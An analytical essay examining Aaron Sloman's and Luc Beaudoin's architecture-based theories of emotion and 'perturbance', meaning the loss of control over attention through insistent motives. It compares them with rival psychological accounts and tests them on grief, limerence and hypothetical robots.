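Forgetting is an architecture-based concept, which means it applies only to systems with the right kinds of parts. The words "forget" and "remember" don't apply to a light switch, because it has no store from which information could be lost.

Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, gives the example of operating systems that run every program to completion before starting another. It is pointless to ask how many levels of priority such a system gives to interruptions, because it has none. Sloman believes that our ordinary words for mental states also presuppose an architecture, without our noticing. Many of these words also express "cluster concepts", which refer to a loose collection of capacities with no agreed subset that is necessary or sufficient. The question "Do insects have emotions?" may therefore have no answer. Whether a particular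 insect has a deliberative layer, however, is an empirical question, though a hard one.

If a fly escapes a swatting hand because an alarm detected the hand and interrupted its feeding, the fly meets the generic definition and has a primary emotion. If it has no deliberative layer, it can't have been apprehensive beforehand or relieved afterwards. Sloman suspects that the everyday word "afraid" isn't definite enough to settle whether it applies to the fly.

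Sloman thinks that newborn babies can't feel humiliated when people laugh at their expressions, just as they can't wonder whether they will have grandchildren. This seems right, because humiliation requires some idea of how one appears to others. He also suggests that a newborn may be unable to feel pain as an adult does, despite convincing outward signs. His case for this is much weaker, because he gives no evidence about which mechanisms newborns lack, and pain would seem to depend more on alarms, which they clearly have, than on managing one's own thoughts. He wants to replace the question "Can a newborn feel pain?" with questions about many types of pain, each requiring a certain architecture. Those questions might help a researcher, but a doctor deciding about an anaesthetic also needs to know which types hurt.

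A deliberative layer is necessary for apprehension but not sufficient. A chess program, unlike the fly, deliberates in Sloman's sense, because it constructs and compares long sequences of moves. But it doesn't need an alarm. When it finds that it is about to lose its queen, it isn't apprehensive, because it is doing nothing else that the discovery could disturb.

Some chess programs are a harder case, because they spend extra time on a move if their assessment of the position suddenly drops. One part of the program has detected something abnormal and altered another process. If the 2005 definition applied word for word to machines, this would be an emotion, and hardly anyone would agree that it is. A defender can reply that any definition broad enough for insects will include some trivial cases. But then having an emotion in the generic sense is no great achievement for a robot, and the interesting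 question about robot B is which kind it has.

Some of Sloman's conclusions are also less informative than they look, because they are true by definition. He defines secondary emotions as those that require a deliberative layer, so an animal without this layer can't have them. The substantive claims are that the states we ordinarily call apprehension and relief are secondary emotions, and that a particular animal has or lacks the layer. The example of the guide supports the first claim fairly well, but the second requires evidence about the animal.

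### What constrains the boxes

An obvious objection is that architectures are easy to invent. Sloman himself insists that behaviour alone doesn't determine an architecture, and a theorist who can add a component whenever the theory fails will never be refuted. Sloman replies that a proposed architecture has to satisfy several other constraints at once.

The architecture must be something that evolution could have produced. Sloman argues that evolution had only about four billion years and one planet, which was too little to search the possible designs unless they were made of partly separate modules. He also suggests how a new layer might begin, though he admits that this is highly speculative. Evolution often copies an existing mechanism and then gradually changes what the copy does. A reactive animal might have a trainable memory that links situations to responses. A second copy of this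 memory could slowly come to be used for predicting what would happen in a possible situation, instead of for choosing how to react to the current one.

The architecture must also run on limited time, memory and energy. This constraint is the most useful because it explains why an agent would have these particular parts. Planning saves storage, as the comparison of robots C and D suggested, but it is slow. The agent therefore needs an alarm for emergencies and a filter to keep trivial matters from interrupting its planning.

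Evidence from brain damage bears mainly on the top layer. Damasio described patients with frontal lobe damage who lost certain kinds of emotion and also the high-level control of thought that people need to run their lives. He inferred that intelligence requires emotion. Sloman rejects that inference but thinks the cases give some support to his view that tertiary emotions depend on the mechanisms that manage thinking.

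Finally, Sloman's demand that a theory explain a wide range of phenomena makes it harder to add boxes at will. A theorist who adds a box to explain an adult ability also has to say what happens in creatures without it.

Together, these constraints make a good case that people have some division between fast reactions, planning and self-monitoring, but they don't show that there are three layers rather than four or five. Sloman acknowledges that some of the boundaries are a matter of taste, and that other researchers prefer to separate reflexes from the rest of the reactive layer.

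Alvarado and colleagues, who were designing an emotional architecture at IBM, object to the evolutionary story. They associate Sloman's layers with the "triune brain", a theory by the neuroscientist Paul MacLean in which a reptilian brain lies inside an old mammalian one, and both lie inside a new mammalian one. Neuroscientists have since found that all three regions take part in most activities. A person who loses the cortex doesn't function like some other animal, and even eating draws on the whole human brain. The objection is less serious for Sloman because his layers are parts of a virtual machine and don't each need their own brain region. Alvarado and colleagues acknowledge that he describes control as cutting across physical structures. But their objection does weaken any argument that infers three layers from the anatomy of the brain.

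Alvarado and colleagues would instead define the layers by the motives they serve. Their four levels control the body's metabolism, responses to the surroundings, attention, and conscious thought about oneself. They point out that even guilt, which Sloman offered as an emotion without bodily changes, produces measurable stress in people. This is a fair correction about human guilt, but it doesn't show that the stress is part of what guilt is, because the same thoughts could cause both.

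### A rival with three levels

Ortony, Norman and Revelle (2003), in *Affect and Proto-affect in Effective Functioning*, also divide the mind into three levels, but they draw the boundaries differently. Their reactive level consists of responses fixed by biology. It marks stimuli as positive or negative, which they call "proto-affect", and it contains no emotions. A baby who spits out something bitter looks disgusted, but in their view disgust requires an interpretation that this level can't provide.

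Their middle level, called "routine", runs well-learned skills such as driving. It has expectations but can't examine itself. They place four "primitive emotions" at this level, which are good or bad feelings about something present or something that may happen. These only become full emotions, which a person can name, at the reflective level, where people plan and think about themselves. Relief, for instance, is a good feeling about a possible bad thing that didn't happen.

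Ortony and colleagues report that one of them was once driving slowly across a dry river bed in Africa when he saw a huge crocodile beside the car. He braked, leaned across to wind up the passenger window, wound up his own, and drove on with his heart pounding. Only then did he realise how terrified he was. Stopping was a poor choice, because the crocodile was very unlikely to climb into a moving car. They explain that well-learned routines and a primitive fear came first, and the full emotion arrived when he interpreted what he had done and felt. Sloman could explain the story equally well by saying that a trained alarm took over and meta-management caught up later.

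The two theories disagree more clearly about where processes belong and what counts as an emotion. Sloman puts planning, and with it relief, on the middle layer, while Ortony and colleagues put both on the top, reflective level. Sloman counts startle as a primary emotion, but Ortony and colleagues would not count a purely reactive startle as an emotion. Sloman's top layer also has its own perception and action components, whereas the reflective level neither receives information directly from the senses nor controls movement, and can only influence the levels below.

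Sloman's constraints give little reason to prefer one design over the other. Both could have evolved, both allow for slow thinking, and Ortony and colleagues also cite damage to the front of the brain in support of their top level. They call many of their assignments of abilities to levels speculative and provisional.

The choice makes a difference to robot B. For Sloman, the robot's top layer contributes to its emotion by trying, and partly failing, to control the robot's planning. Ortony and colleagues require the top level to interpret a feeling, which they define as a read-out of changes in the body and in awareness and attention. Robot B has no heart rate to monitor, but it monitors its planning and could detect that its attention keeps wandering. To have a full emotion by their standard, it would also have to understand the wandering as a response to the loss of its partner.

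## Perturbance: losing control of attention

Robot B has a mechanism for steering its planning back to work, but the effect never lasts. To explain how such a mechanism can keep failing without being broken, the Birmingham group separated the processes that bring a motive to an agent's attention from those that decide what to do about it. An agent can therefore decide against a motive and still have its attention drawn back to it.

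### From motive to interruption

The mountain guide is sitting in the hut, planning the next day's route, which has nothing to do with the famous climber who humiliated her. But her reactive layer keeps running while she plans, and it generates a motive to answer his remark.

Before this motive can reach her planning, it receives a level of insistence, which Beaudoin and colleagues describe as a rough estimate of its importance and urgency. The estimate must be quick and can't involve deliberation, because it is meant to protect deliberation. Similarly, a secretary can't protect the boss's time by asking the boss about every caller. But the estimate relies on rules of thumb, so it can be wrong, and an insult from a famous man may get a high rating even though it will hardly matter by the weekend.

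The attention filter then compares the motive's insistence with a threshold, which varies with circumstances. Beaudoin and colleagues imagine a hungry agent that detects a rare source of energy. Its motive to approach would usually get through the filter. But if the agent is under attack, the threshold may be so high that the motive never reaches its deliberative processes.

A motive that passes the filter "surfaces", meaning that deliberative processes begin to consider it. The guide isn't yet committed to anything. She can plan a reply, reject the idea, or put off thinking about it until she has finished the route. Meta-management handles putting it off, since that is a decision about when to think.

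Suppose she rejects the idea in her deliberative layer. The motive and its insistence came from faster processes, which may carry on as before. When she next sees the climber, or just pauses over the map, the motive becomes active again, receives the same high insistence and passes the same filter. Beaudoin and colleagues remark that people can't make themselves remember a phone number simply by resolving to. People probably can't make themselves forget an insult that way either.

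Thinking about the motive may even help sustain it. Beaudoin has proposed that the brain treats attempts to recall information as a sign that it is worth keeping accessible. This would fit the well-established finding that repeated recall strengthens a memory, and would mean that the guide makes the remark easier to remember each time she goes over it. But a memory can be easy to recall without being intrusive, as when people know their own address perfectly but seldom think about it.

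### A worked example

Suppose insistence and the threshold are both numbers between 0 and 1, with values invented for illustration. While the guide plans, her threshold is 0.6. The motive to reply has an insistence of 0.8, so it gets through, and it returns with the same insistence each time she rejects it. Meanwhile, a client at the next table has a bad headache and has begun to slur his words, which can be a sign of dangerous altitude sickness. The motive to examine him has an insistence of 0.85.

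| What the guide's meta-management achieves | Threshold | Motive to reply | Motive to examine the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.8, gets through | 0.85, gets through |
| It makes the reply less insistent | 0.6 | 0.5, blocked | 0.85, gets through |
| It raises the threshold | 0.9 | 0.8, blocked | 0.85, blocked |

If the guide can bring the motive to reply down to 0.5, perhaps by reminding herself that this climber insults everybody, she has kept control. If she tries and it stays at 0.8, she is in a state of perturbance. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lets her finish the route undisturbed, but she doesn't notice that her client is seriously ill. Sloman allows for alarms and very intense sensations that can exceed even a high threshold, but a slight change in the client's speech might not set off an alarm.

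A threshold of 0.82 would block the reply and let the emergency through, but the guide would have to know both values in advance to choose it. On another evening the insult might have a value of 0.9 and the emergency 0.7, and then no threshold would block the insult and let the emergency through. Beaudoin and colleagues conclude that perfect mechanisms for insistence and filtering are impossible.

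They also regard a single scale with a single threshold as a simplification. An agent might not store insistence as a number, and it might have different rules for different situations. For example, a parent could learn to let through anything that looks like a threat to her child, whatever else she is doing.

Besides interrupting the guide, the motive to reply might take up part of her mental capacity, so that she keeps planning but more slowly. It might also make her thinking more cautious or more concrete. These effects may be why the wording of the definition has changed. *Computational Modelling Of Motive-Management Processes* (Sloman, Beaudoin and Wright, 1994) refers to a "partial loss of control of attention", while the 2017 slides by Beaudoin and colleagues refer to a loss of control "of executive functions, not of attention". Executive functions are the processes people use to plan,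 decide and manage their own thinking, so the newer wording covers a guide who keeps her attention on the map but plans badly.

### A tendency that may not show

Perturbance is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. If the stove in the hut catches fire, the guide's threshold jumps to 0.95, and for ten minutes she thinks only about the fire. The motive to reply is still at 0.8, she still couldn't lower it if she tried, and it will get through again once the fire is out. She is therefore in a state of perturbance even during the fire, when the motive doesn't disrupt her thinking.

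A person can be in a state of perturbance without struggling to control her attention, because the definition concerns what would happen if meta-management tried to intervene. Someone who has just fallen in love may happily think about the other person all afternoon without once trying to stop. If she could turn to her work as soon as she wanted to, she is only daydreaming, but otherwise she is in a state of perturbance, even though she doesn't know it yet.

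This makes perturbance harder to detect than interruption. A researcher would have to ask her to put the subject aside and then see whether it came back. Even if it did, she might not have tried very hard. According to Beaudoin and colleagues, nobody had yet studied whether people can perceive perturbance in one another, or how a machine might do it. A robot's designer can do better by setting the threshold, running the robot's meta-management and observing the effect of the motive's insistence.

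### Importance, urgency, mood and repetition

A motive's importance is how much it matters, and its urgency is how soon it will be too late to act. Its intensity, in Beaudoin's terms, is how strongly it drives behaviour. Insistence is different from all three. Making a will is important, but most people can go for months without thinking of it. Moving the car before the parking runs out may be urgent, but the driver can forget. An agent works best when insistence roughly follows importance and urgency. Even then, it can get into trouble if an important motive is insistent but more thinking about it won't help.

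An ordinary interruption ends when the agent has dealt with it. If the guide's phone rings, she answers it and goes back to the map. Simon identified emotion with interruption, but perturbance requires a motive that tends to return, or to keep influencing her, despite her efforts.

A mood needn't be about anything in particular. A gloomy guide may expect the worst of both the weather and her clients. Beaudoin and colleagues don't count moods as perturbances, because in perturbance particular content persistently tends to come to mind. Gloom might well make the insult more insistent, but it would then be one of the causes of her perturbance rather than the perturbance itself.

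"Repetitive thought" includes some states that aren't perturbance and leaves out some that are. Watkins included planning, problem solving and reflection in the term. An actor who goes through his lines thirty times before a performance is thinking repetitively but has full control over it. During the fire, the guide is in a state of perturbance but has no repetitive thoughts about the climber. Beaudoin and colleagues also dislike the word "thought", because what comes back is often a wish or an urge that the person then has to assess.

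### Four test cases

Beaudoin and colleagues treat an earworm, a tune that someone can't get out of his head, as an extreme case of perturbance. At the limit, the tune could have no importance, urgency or intensity and still be insistent. If insistence is an estimate of importance and urgency, the estimate is then completely wrong. But it isn't clear that a tune is a motive. They define a motivator, their broader term for motives and the states that produce them, as something that includes a positive or negative evaluation and tends to influence behaviour. Someone can have a tune going round in his head without liking or disliking it. They also allow perturbance to extend to some alarms, which can disturb deliberation without representing anything, and an earworm might fit better there.

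Beaudoin gives music a larger role in a 2026 essay, *More about the significance of mental perturbance*. He claims that artists use repetition because it resembles perturbance, and that a repeated phrase can hold an audience's attention by keeping an expectation active without resolving it. He gives no evidence for this, and repetition has other uses in songs, such as making them easy to remember and sing.

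A mathematician so absorbed in a proof that she misses lunch has a high threshold for interruption, and her attention is where she wants it. She is in a state of perturbance only if she couldn't stop. Suppose that at midnight she decides to sleep, but the proof keeps coming back to mind. Her thoughts may be the same ones she had at noon, but she is now in a state of perturbance because her attempts to control them fail.

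Beaudoin's theory is that this happens so often in bed because there is little else to compete for attention and tiredness makes it harder to postpone a subject. He also supposes that the brain takes insistent motives as a signal to delay sleep. From this he derived a technique of imagining a series of unrelated scenes, which are supposed to keep the motives out and imitate the drifting imagery people have as they fall asleep. In 2020, he and his colleagues left open whether the technique would stand up to thorough experiments. Even if it did, that would only weakly support the theory, since counting sheep is also meant to occupy the mind.

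**Addiction.** Beaudoin and colleagues describe the motives in addiction as both insistent and intense, but a motive can take over someone's attention without controlling his behaviour. A former smoker, for example, may spend a whole meeting thinking about cigarettes and never smoke one. The reverse can happen in a current smoker, who may light a cigarette while absorbed in conversation and not notice until it is half gone. Perturbance describes the former smoker's thinking, but it doesn't by itself explain why other people start smoking again.

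Sloman noticed that people call love an emotion and then admit that they love their families without being in an emotional state. He explains that this sort of love is an attitude, made up mainly of dispositions that are dormant most of the time. But perturbance is also a disposition, so we need to know why someone who calmly loves their spouse for forty years isn't in a state of perturbance all that time.

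The guide's disposition seems to be closer to disruption than the husband's. The guide's motive is already highly insistent, even when a fire keeps it from surfacing. While all is well, the husband's motives concerning his wife have low insistence, and he can easily set them aside. If she failed to come home one night, they would become highly insistent, and he would then be in a state of perturbance. That possibility doesn't put him in one now, just as a beach isn't fragile because someone could turn its sand into glass. Beaudoin describes this change in insistence in *What is grief and what causes it to endure?*, an essay that begins with love. When a threat to a relationship passes, insistence subsides and other activities can go on. If the person can't resolve the threat, insistence may stay high.

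### Control that was never there

If perturbance requires something like meta-management, as Sloman holds, newborn babies may be incapable of it. A hungry newborn may be unable to attend to anything but its hunger, but on this view it hasn't lost control of its attention, because it never had that control. Sloman clearly doesn't mean his definition to include a baby without meta-management, though read literally it might, since no attempt by meta-management can succeed if there is none to make the attempt.

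We can infer little about how bad a baby's state is from the fact that it doesn't count as perturbance. An alarm that takes over the whole infant could be worse for it than an intrusive thought is for an adult. If children gain control over their thinking gradually, perturbance should also become possible gradually.

Most animals would be excluded too, because Beaudoin and colleagues, like Sloman, think that few species can monitor and deliberately control their own deliberation. A dog that keeps leaving its food to go back to the door its owner used to come through is in a state of perturbance only if it has some ability to manage its attention. Sloman also mentions people with degenerative brain disease. Oddly, someone whose disease slowly destroyed her control over her thoughts would at some point stop being in a state of perturbance, even if the same worry went on filling her mind.

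Sloman's argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. An agent could have an attention filter that keeps its planning on track, but nothing that monitors the planning. If the filter got stuck and let everything through, trivial motives would constantly interrupt the agent, and it would be natural to say that it had lost control of its attention. So an agent must have had some control in order to lose it, but it doesn't obviously need the ability to observe its own thinking. Sloman can include that ability in his definition of perturbance, but then his conclusion about simple animals depends on the definition as well as on facts about the animals.

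### What to call it

Beaudoin coined "perturbance" to avoid the dispute over the word "emotion", and specified the concept in his 1994 doctoral thesis. After Beaudoin left the field for a time, Sloman went back to "emotion" and called these states "tertiary emotions", to distinguish them from Damasio's primary and secondary emotions.

Sloman's term has some merit because it groups humiliation with startle and apprehension, which encourages readers to compare the mechanisms behind them. But using it commits him to the claim that these states are emotions, which the critics had denied. Readers may also confuse his terminology with that of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who made his own distinction between primary, secondary and tertiary processes.

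For a while, Beaudoin used both names. In the abstract for the 2017 talk, he and his colleagues referred to "a class of emotions" called perturbance or tertiary emotions. In the 2020 paper, they restored "perturbance" for the original reason and replaced "primary emotions" with "alarms". They cited a survey by the psychologist Carroll Izard, who had asked 34 emotion researchers for definitions and got widely varying answers.

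Beaudoin (2026) also says, in *Why You Can't Stop Thinking About Them*, that emotion researchers now agree that emotions are short-lived, whereas grief and infatuation can last for months. If so, calling these long states emotions would be a mistake by the researchers' own standards. That agreement is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the same researchers can't agree on what an emotion is. The 2020 paper makes the more careful claim that some leading theories limit emotions to a few hours at most. This narrower claim is enough for his purpose, because someone who accepts such a theory can study a three-month perturbance without giving up the theory.

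The new word adds a step to the argument, however, because Sloman and Croucher claimed that robots would have *emotions*. Researchers who show that a robot can be in a state of perturbance still have to argue that this state is an emotion, or at least an important part of one.

### Too broad and too narrow

Critics can object that perturbance covers states that aren't emotions, such as having an earworm or being preoccupied with an unfinished proof. Beaudoin and colleagues can accept this, since they want the concept to bring together emotional episodes, obsession, craving and insomnia, and they urge readers not to equate it with emotion. This reply is fair, but it means that something other than loss of control must make grief an emotion, such as what its motives are about or how the person evaluates the loss.

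Critics can also object that perturbance leaves out very brief emotions. The philosopher Dan Lloyd offers a possible counterexample in his *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, a response to the 1996 paper by Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin. While thinking about the paper, he watched his one-year-old daughter opening and closing a cabinet door. He thought how terrible it would be to lose a loved one, felt a pang of love for her, and for a moment couldn't continue thinking about the paper. He called such feelings perturbances. A perturbance can be brief, but Lloyd doesn't say that he tried to go on with his work and failed. If he could have returned to it at once, he had an emotion and an interruption but no perturbance. Sloman would assign many very short emotions, such as being startled, to alarms.

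Controlled emotions are more of a problem for the dispositional definition. A surgeon may be afraid during a difficult operation and still keep her mind on it. The definition can include her if fear would take over her attention as soon as she relaxed, but not if she could calm herself whenever she chose, although most people would still say she had been afraid. Scarantino argues in *Exploring the Roles of Emotions in Self-Control* that emotions can support self-control as much as impair it. Anger at an injustice might keep a lawyer working on a dull appeal for months. Perturbance seems to be the wrong concept for such cases, at least while the anger supports the work.

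We also can't identify someone's emotion just from the fact that it captures their attention. Mitchell (2022) points out in *Emotion and attention* that fear, happiness, disgust and admiration affect attention in different ways. He explains the differences by each emotion's function, which depends on the kind of value the emotion is concerned with. A defender of perturbance would have to attribute the differences to the motives involved, such as a motive to escape in fear and perhaps one to emulate in admiration. That could work, but the explanation would then rest mostly on the motives rather than on the loss of control over attention.

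Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996), in *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, made a similar complaint. They found perturbance "potentially very interesting", but thought it too limited to explain human emotions if it meant only a disturbance of attention and similar processes. They wanted a theory centred on motives. The later versions partly meet this objection, since Beaudoin and colleagues now define the state by insistent motives and allow it to affect planning and decisions as well as attention.

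### Scherer and Moors

In 2020, Beaudoin and colleagues compared perturbance with two psychological theories of emotional episodes. Klaus Scherer's Component Process Model, like their account, treats these episodes as emergent, meaning that they result from the interaction of several components. But in Scherer's model, the person's motivation, thinking, expression, bodily reactions and experience must become synchronised, and this synchrony serves a function. Perturbance needs no such synchrony, and Beaudoin and colleagues say that it has no function of its own. It is a side effect of the motive generators and the filter, which do have functions, though it can matter a great deal to the agent.

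The philosopher Margaret Boden, in a commentary that Beaudoin quotes in his essay on the significance of perturbance, praised the 1996 paper for arguing that no complex intelligent system can do without emotions, which she called "controlling and scheduling mechanisms". On the 2020 account, perturbance is not one of these mechanisms, though the mechanisms themselves may be essential.

Agnes Moors is closer to this position. As Beaudoin and colleagues describe her theory, she keeps the idea of an emotional episode but sees no use for emotion as a separate control mechanism, and wants to explain the episodes with an architecture that accounts for all behaviour. Some of its processes respond directly to stimuli and others pursue goals, and it favours the goal-directed ones even during emotional episodes. Beaudoin and colleagues likewise deny that a person in a state of perturbance has switched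 to simply reacting to stimuli. They acknowledge that Moors has connected her theory more closely with experiments and predictions, and they suggest combining her two-level architecture with H-CogAff.

The three accounts seem to treat the guide's evening differently. When the climber made his remark, she flushed, her heart raced and she wanted to leave the room, which is the kind of synchronised episode Scherer has in mind. Three hours later, she is lying in her bunk with a steady pulse, still composing replies. Scherer could say that the emotion ended long ago, while for Beaudoin the perturbance has lasted all evening. Beaudoin reports once asking Scherer at a conference whether the attentional aspects of emotion were important. Scherer "seemed to answer in the negative", though a remembered exchange is weak evidence of what he thinks.

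For Moors, the guide may simply be pursuing the goal of repairing her reputation. This explanation is simpler than one that needs insistence and a filter, and it would be enough if the guide cared more about her reputation than about getting some sleep. But suppose she would choose sleep every time she considered the question, and the replies kept coming anyway. A goal-based explanation would then have to account for why her attention keeps returning to a goal she ranks lower, which would require something very like insistence.

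## Grief as the test case

Grief is a good test of the theory of perturbance because bereaved people often complain that they can't control what they think about. Grief is also hard to assign to any single part of the mind. In the opening chapter of *From Animals to Robots and Back* (2014), a collection in Sloman's honour, Dean Petters credits Sloman with showing that understanding grief requires explaining how the architecture of a complete agent could produce it. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin made the main attempt to do so in their 1996 paper.

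### From mourners' reports to mechanisms

Wright and colleagues started with bereaved people's descriptions of their own grief. Castelfranchi and Miceli thought the paper explained four features of these reports especially well: mourners have intrusive thoughts connected with the loss, reject some beliefs because they are too painful, find ways of coping, and have motives concerning the grief itself. They said psychological models usually explain these features less specifically.

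Suppose Martin's sister Clare has died, after he rang her every evening for twenty years. During a meeting, he finds himself thinking about the hospital. He knows she is dead, but pushes away the thought that he will never hear her voice again. He takes on extra work to keep his mind busy. He wants the pain to stop, and is then ashamed of wanting that.

The explanation starts from Martin's attachment structure, which consists of the motives, beliefs, plans and habits he has built around Clare. Beaudoin and colleagues quote the 1996 paper's definition of grief as "an extended process of cognitive reorganization". The process involves negatively evaluated perturbances caused by an attachment structure reacting to news of a death.

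Thoughts of the hospital intrude because this structure generates highly insistent motives and Martin can deliberate about only a few things at once. Wright and colleagues analyse pain as involving a disposition to end or reduce some state, so a painful thought gives him a motive to stop thinking it. The extra work and the shame both involve meta-management. He takes on the work to control his attention, and he can be ashamed of wanting the pain to stop only because he can notice and judge his own motives.

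### Why the motives keep coming

Beaudoin set out the current form of the theory in a series of essays in 2026. He describes an attachment structure as spread throughout the architecture, affecting both fast reactions and deliberation. The table shows how a few parts of Martin's attachment structure might work.

| Part of the structure | While Clare was alive | After her death |
|---|---|---|
| Motive generator | A funny story at work made him want to tell her | A funny story still makes him want to tell her |
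| Rule for assigning insistence | On icy nights, worry about her driving got high insistence | The worry gets through his filter before he remembers |
| Plan | They would rent a cottage together in July | Any mention of July brings back a plan for two people |
| Habit | He picked up the phone at seven | He picks up the phone at seven |

While Clare was alive, Martin could satisfy most of these motives easily. He rang her, told her the story, and stopped thinking about it. Now he can only reject them, which leaves the generators that produced them intact. Beaudoin calls this a "discontinuity between knowledge and control". Martin knows that Clare is dead, but much of his mind still works as if he could reach her.

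Such motives could take over his deliberation. If the structure produces forty a day and he needs five minutes to put each one aside, he spends more than three hours on them. Before her death, he might have dealt with the same forty in a few minutes, many of them out of habit.

He also imagines how things might have gone differently. Suppose he once told Clare not to bother the doctor about a cough. Going over a mistake normally helps people correct it or avoid repeating it. Here it produces a motive to make amends to someone who is dead, which is how Beaudoin explains why guilt so often accompanies grief.

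### Why reorganisation is slow

Beaudoin compares grieving to moving to a country where people drive on the other side of the road. A driver can learn the new rule in a second, but still has to retrain where she looks, what she expects and how she turns. Similarly, Martin has to change many habits and expectations, and he has little direct control over the processes that make his motives insistent.

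The comparison suggests why some parts of grief might last much longer than others. Suppose each habit needs ten corrections before it fades. Martin's daily habit of ringing at seven would fade in ten days and a Sunday habit in ten weeks, but a Christmas habit would take ten years. Real habits won't fade so regularly, but the difference in timing would help explain why grief can return sharply on anniversaries.

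Beaudoin and colleagues say that detaching from someone requires extensive rumination, which can itself maintain the perturbance. Other people can prolong it too. In the third of his essays on grief, Beaudoin discusses a play by Christian Bégin in which a rich man's will tells his family to divide his money according to their needs. They have to keep arguing about what he meant, so he continues to give them new motives after his death.

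Beaudoin also suggests that these mechanisms may have evolved when separation was often temporary. A parent who gave up on a missing child after an hour would have done worse than one who couldn't stop thinking about where to look. This is plausible for a child who has wandered off, but Beaudoin needs his other claim, that knowledge has little control over insistence, to explain why the motives would persist after the parent had buried the child.

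The account cannot predict how long grief should last. According to StatPearls' *Grief Reaction and Prolonged Grief Disorder* (2023), a reference article for clinicians, most people recover adequately within a year. The account would fit equally well if recovery usually took a month or ten years, because nobody has measured how large an attachment structure is or how quickly its parts change.

Wright and colleagues did not claim that the human mind has this architecture, so their analysis supports only the conclusion that an agent built in roughly this way could grieve as mourners describe. Since they used mourners' reports to guide the analysis, its fit with those reports is not independent evidence. Castelfranchi and Miceli called the architecture "quite speculative" and noted that researchers had formalised and programmed it less fully than other agent architectures of the time, but they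 found it more psychologically interesting.

### Lasting for months, showing for minutes

Because perturbance is a disposition, Martin's perturbance can last for months while disrupting his thinking for only part of each day. A burst pipe may take all his attention for an hour, but his attachment structure is still largely intact, and the motives it produces return once he has fixed the pipe.

Theories that limit emotions to a few hours have trouble with the duration of grief. A defender of such a theory can say that Martin has hundreds of short emotions, such as sadness at seven o'clock and anger at the doctor on Tuesday, and that "grief" is just a name for the series. But the defender has to explain why these emotions belong together and why they keep happening. An attachment structure would explain both, and the defender could adopt that explanation too. The duration of grief therefore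 gives psychologists more reason to explain something longer than an episode than to use the word "emotion" in a particular way.

Appraisal theories face a further difficulty. They hold that an emotion begins when a person evaluates something that is happening, but nothing new has happened to Martin at seven o'clock on an ordinary evening. Beaudoin and colleagues think it is often better to say that a cue has activated a motive the person already had. An appraisal theorist could answer that Martin evaluates the loss again each time he remembers it. That may be true, but it does not explain why he keeps remembering it when he is trying to work.

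### Infatuation

Beaudoin and colleagues apply the same account to limerence, the psychologist Dorothy Tennov's term for the attraction phase of romantic love. They quote a diary from Tennov's 1979 book: "Every thought winds back to you no matter how hard I try". Researchers disagree about what an emotion is, but those who study romantic love seem to agree that intrusive thinking is a defining feature of limerence. In their 2017 slides, Beaudoin and colleagues add that limerence is practical to study because it often lasts for months and sometimes for years, and a university campus has plenty of potential participants.

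On their account, limerence builds an attachment structure and grief dismantles one. A person in love acquires new motives concerning the other person, new generators for such motives, and new rules that make them insistent. Limerence can also loosen an older attachment, making it easier to leave a partner or forget a former love. If the new love ends badly, the person has to dismantle the structure they have just built, so heartbreak shares something with both limerence and grief.

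The comparison also shows that the size of an attachment structure can't explain how much it intrudes. Someone can be infatuated after two meetings, when the structure is presumably small. A couple happily married for forty years have a huge one, but usually have no trouble thinking about other things.

A better explanation is that the motives intrude when the agent can't satisfy them or doesn't know whether it will be able to. Tennov found that people in limerence are very sensitive to signs that the other person returns their feelings, and Beaudoin says that uncertainty and threat make motives about a loved one more insistent. The size of the structure may matter more for how long grief lasts, since a larger one takes longer to reorganise.

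### Pain and consciousness

Wright and colleagues set aside the question of what grief feels like. Margaret Boden, whose commentary Beaudoin reproduces, expected critics to object that consciousness may be the most important part of an emotion, but she defended the omission. Mourners often describe their grief in terms of what they can't stop thinking or wanting, so a theory of control covers much of what they report. Psychologists in general also set consciousness aside, because philosophers don't yet understand the concept.

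Boden's strongest point was that Wright and colleagues had shown what sort of information-processing system a mind must be in order to grieve. Novelists had already described grief, and philosophers had analysed the love from which its complexity derives. Her claim seems slightly overstated, since they offered one design that might work and did not rule out others. She also thought they had laid the groundwork for a systematic approach to therapy, and she looked forward to the programs they had begun to write.

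Lloyd thought the authors conceded too much when they said they had left experience out. They used first-person reports to guide their analysis, which explained why mourners experience their losses as they do. He thought it left mainly the pain unexplained, and he proposed an explanation of that too. Normally, an insistent motive to get rid of something painful leads to a plan. In grief, no plan can replace the loss, so the motive meets a "vacuum where a plan should be". Lloyd suggested that this collision is the pain. The unanswered insistence would make it hateful, and the missing plan would leave it partly without content, which would explain why people find it so hard to describe or remember.

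This is an ingenious idea, but a mathematician who badly wants to prove a theorem and doesn't know how to proceed also has an insistent motive without a plan, and she is usually frustrated rather than anguished. If she learns that the theorem is false, she can normally give up the motive, whereas Martin's persists even though he knows that nothing can satisfy it. That may explain why his pain lasts, but we would still need to know why it hurts more than frustration.

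In *Response to the Commentaries*, Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996) took a more cautious idea from Lloyd and accepted that their architecture would have to account for it. A person who is already suffering may discover that nothing can be done about the cause, then suffer more from feeling helpless. But this extra suffering comes on top of the original pain, which Lloyd had tried to explain.

### Is grief only reorganisation?

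Castelfranchi and Miceli objected that the paper had "unduly restricted" the role of grief to a need for cognitive reorganisation and neglected its other possible functions. They also warned that using grief as an example of lost control could give a distorted view of it. This second point seems right. On Clare's birthday, Martin might spend the afternoon looking through photographs and thinking about her because he wants to. He would be grieving but still in control of his attention.

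Wright and colleagues answered the commentary's complaint that an information-processing account is too limited to explain human emotion, but not its charge about the functions of grief. They said they meant "information processing" as engineers who write aircraft control software use the term. They claimed that, in a suitable architecture, such processes could have all the causal powers that states like pain and pleasure require. They admitted that this was not obvious and left the defence for another occasion.

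Beaudoin's 2026 account is a partial reply. He suggests that people may learn from the pain of grief how much an attachment is worth. Prolonged grief may also show others how deep and lasting a person's commitments are, and feeling the grief may be the most convincing way to show this. He and his colleagues made a similar argument about limerence in 2020. Someone who can't stop thinking about a potential partner is devoting scarce mental resources to that person, which is a signal that may be hard to fake.

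These suggestions are tentative, and they are hard to reconcile with the view in the 2020 paper that perturbance has no function. Beaudoin could say that perturbance began as a side effect and later evolved a function in grief. He would then need evidence that people who grieved more benefited from it, such as by being trusted more.

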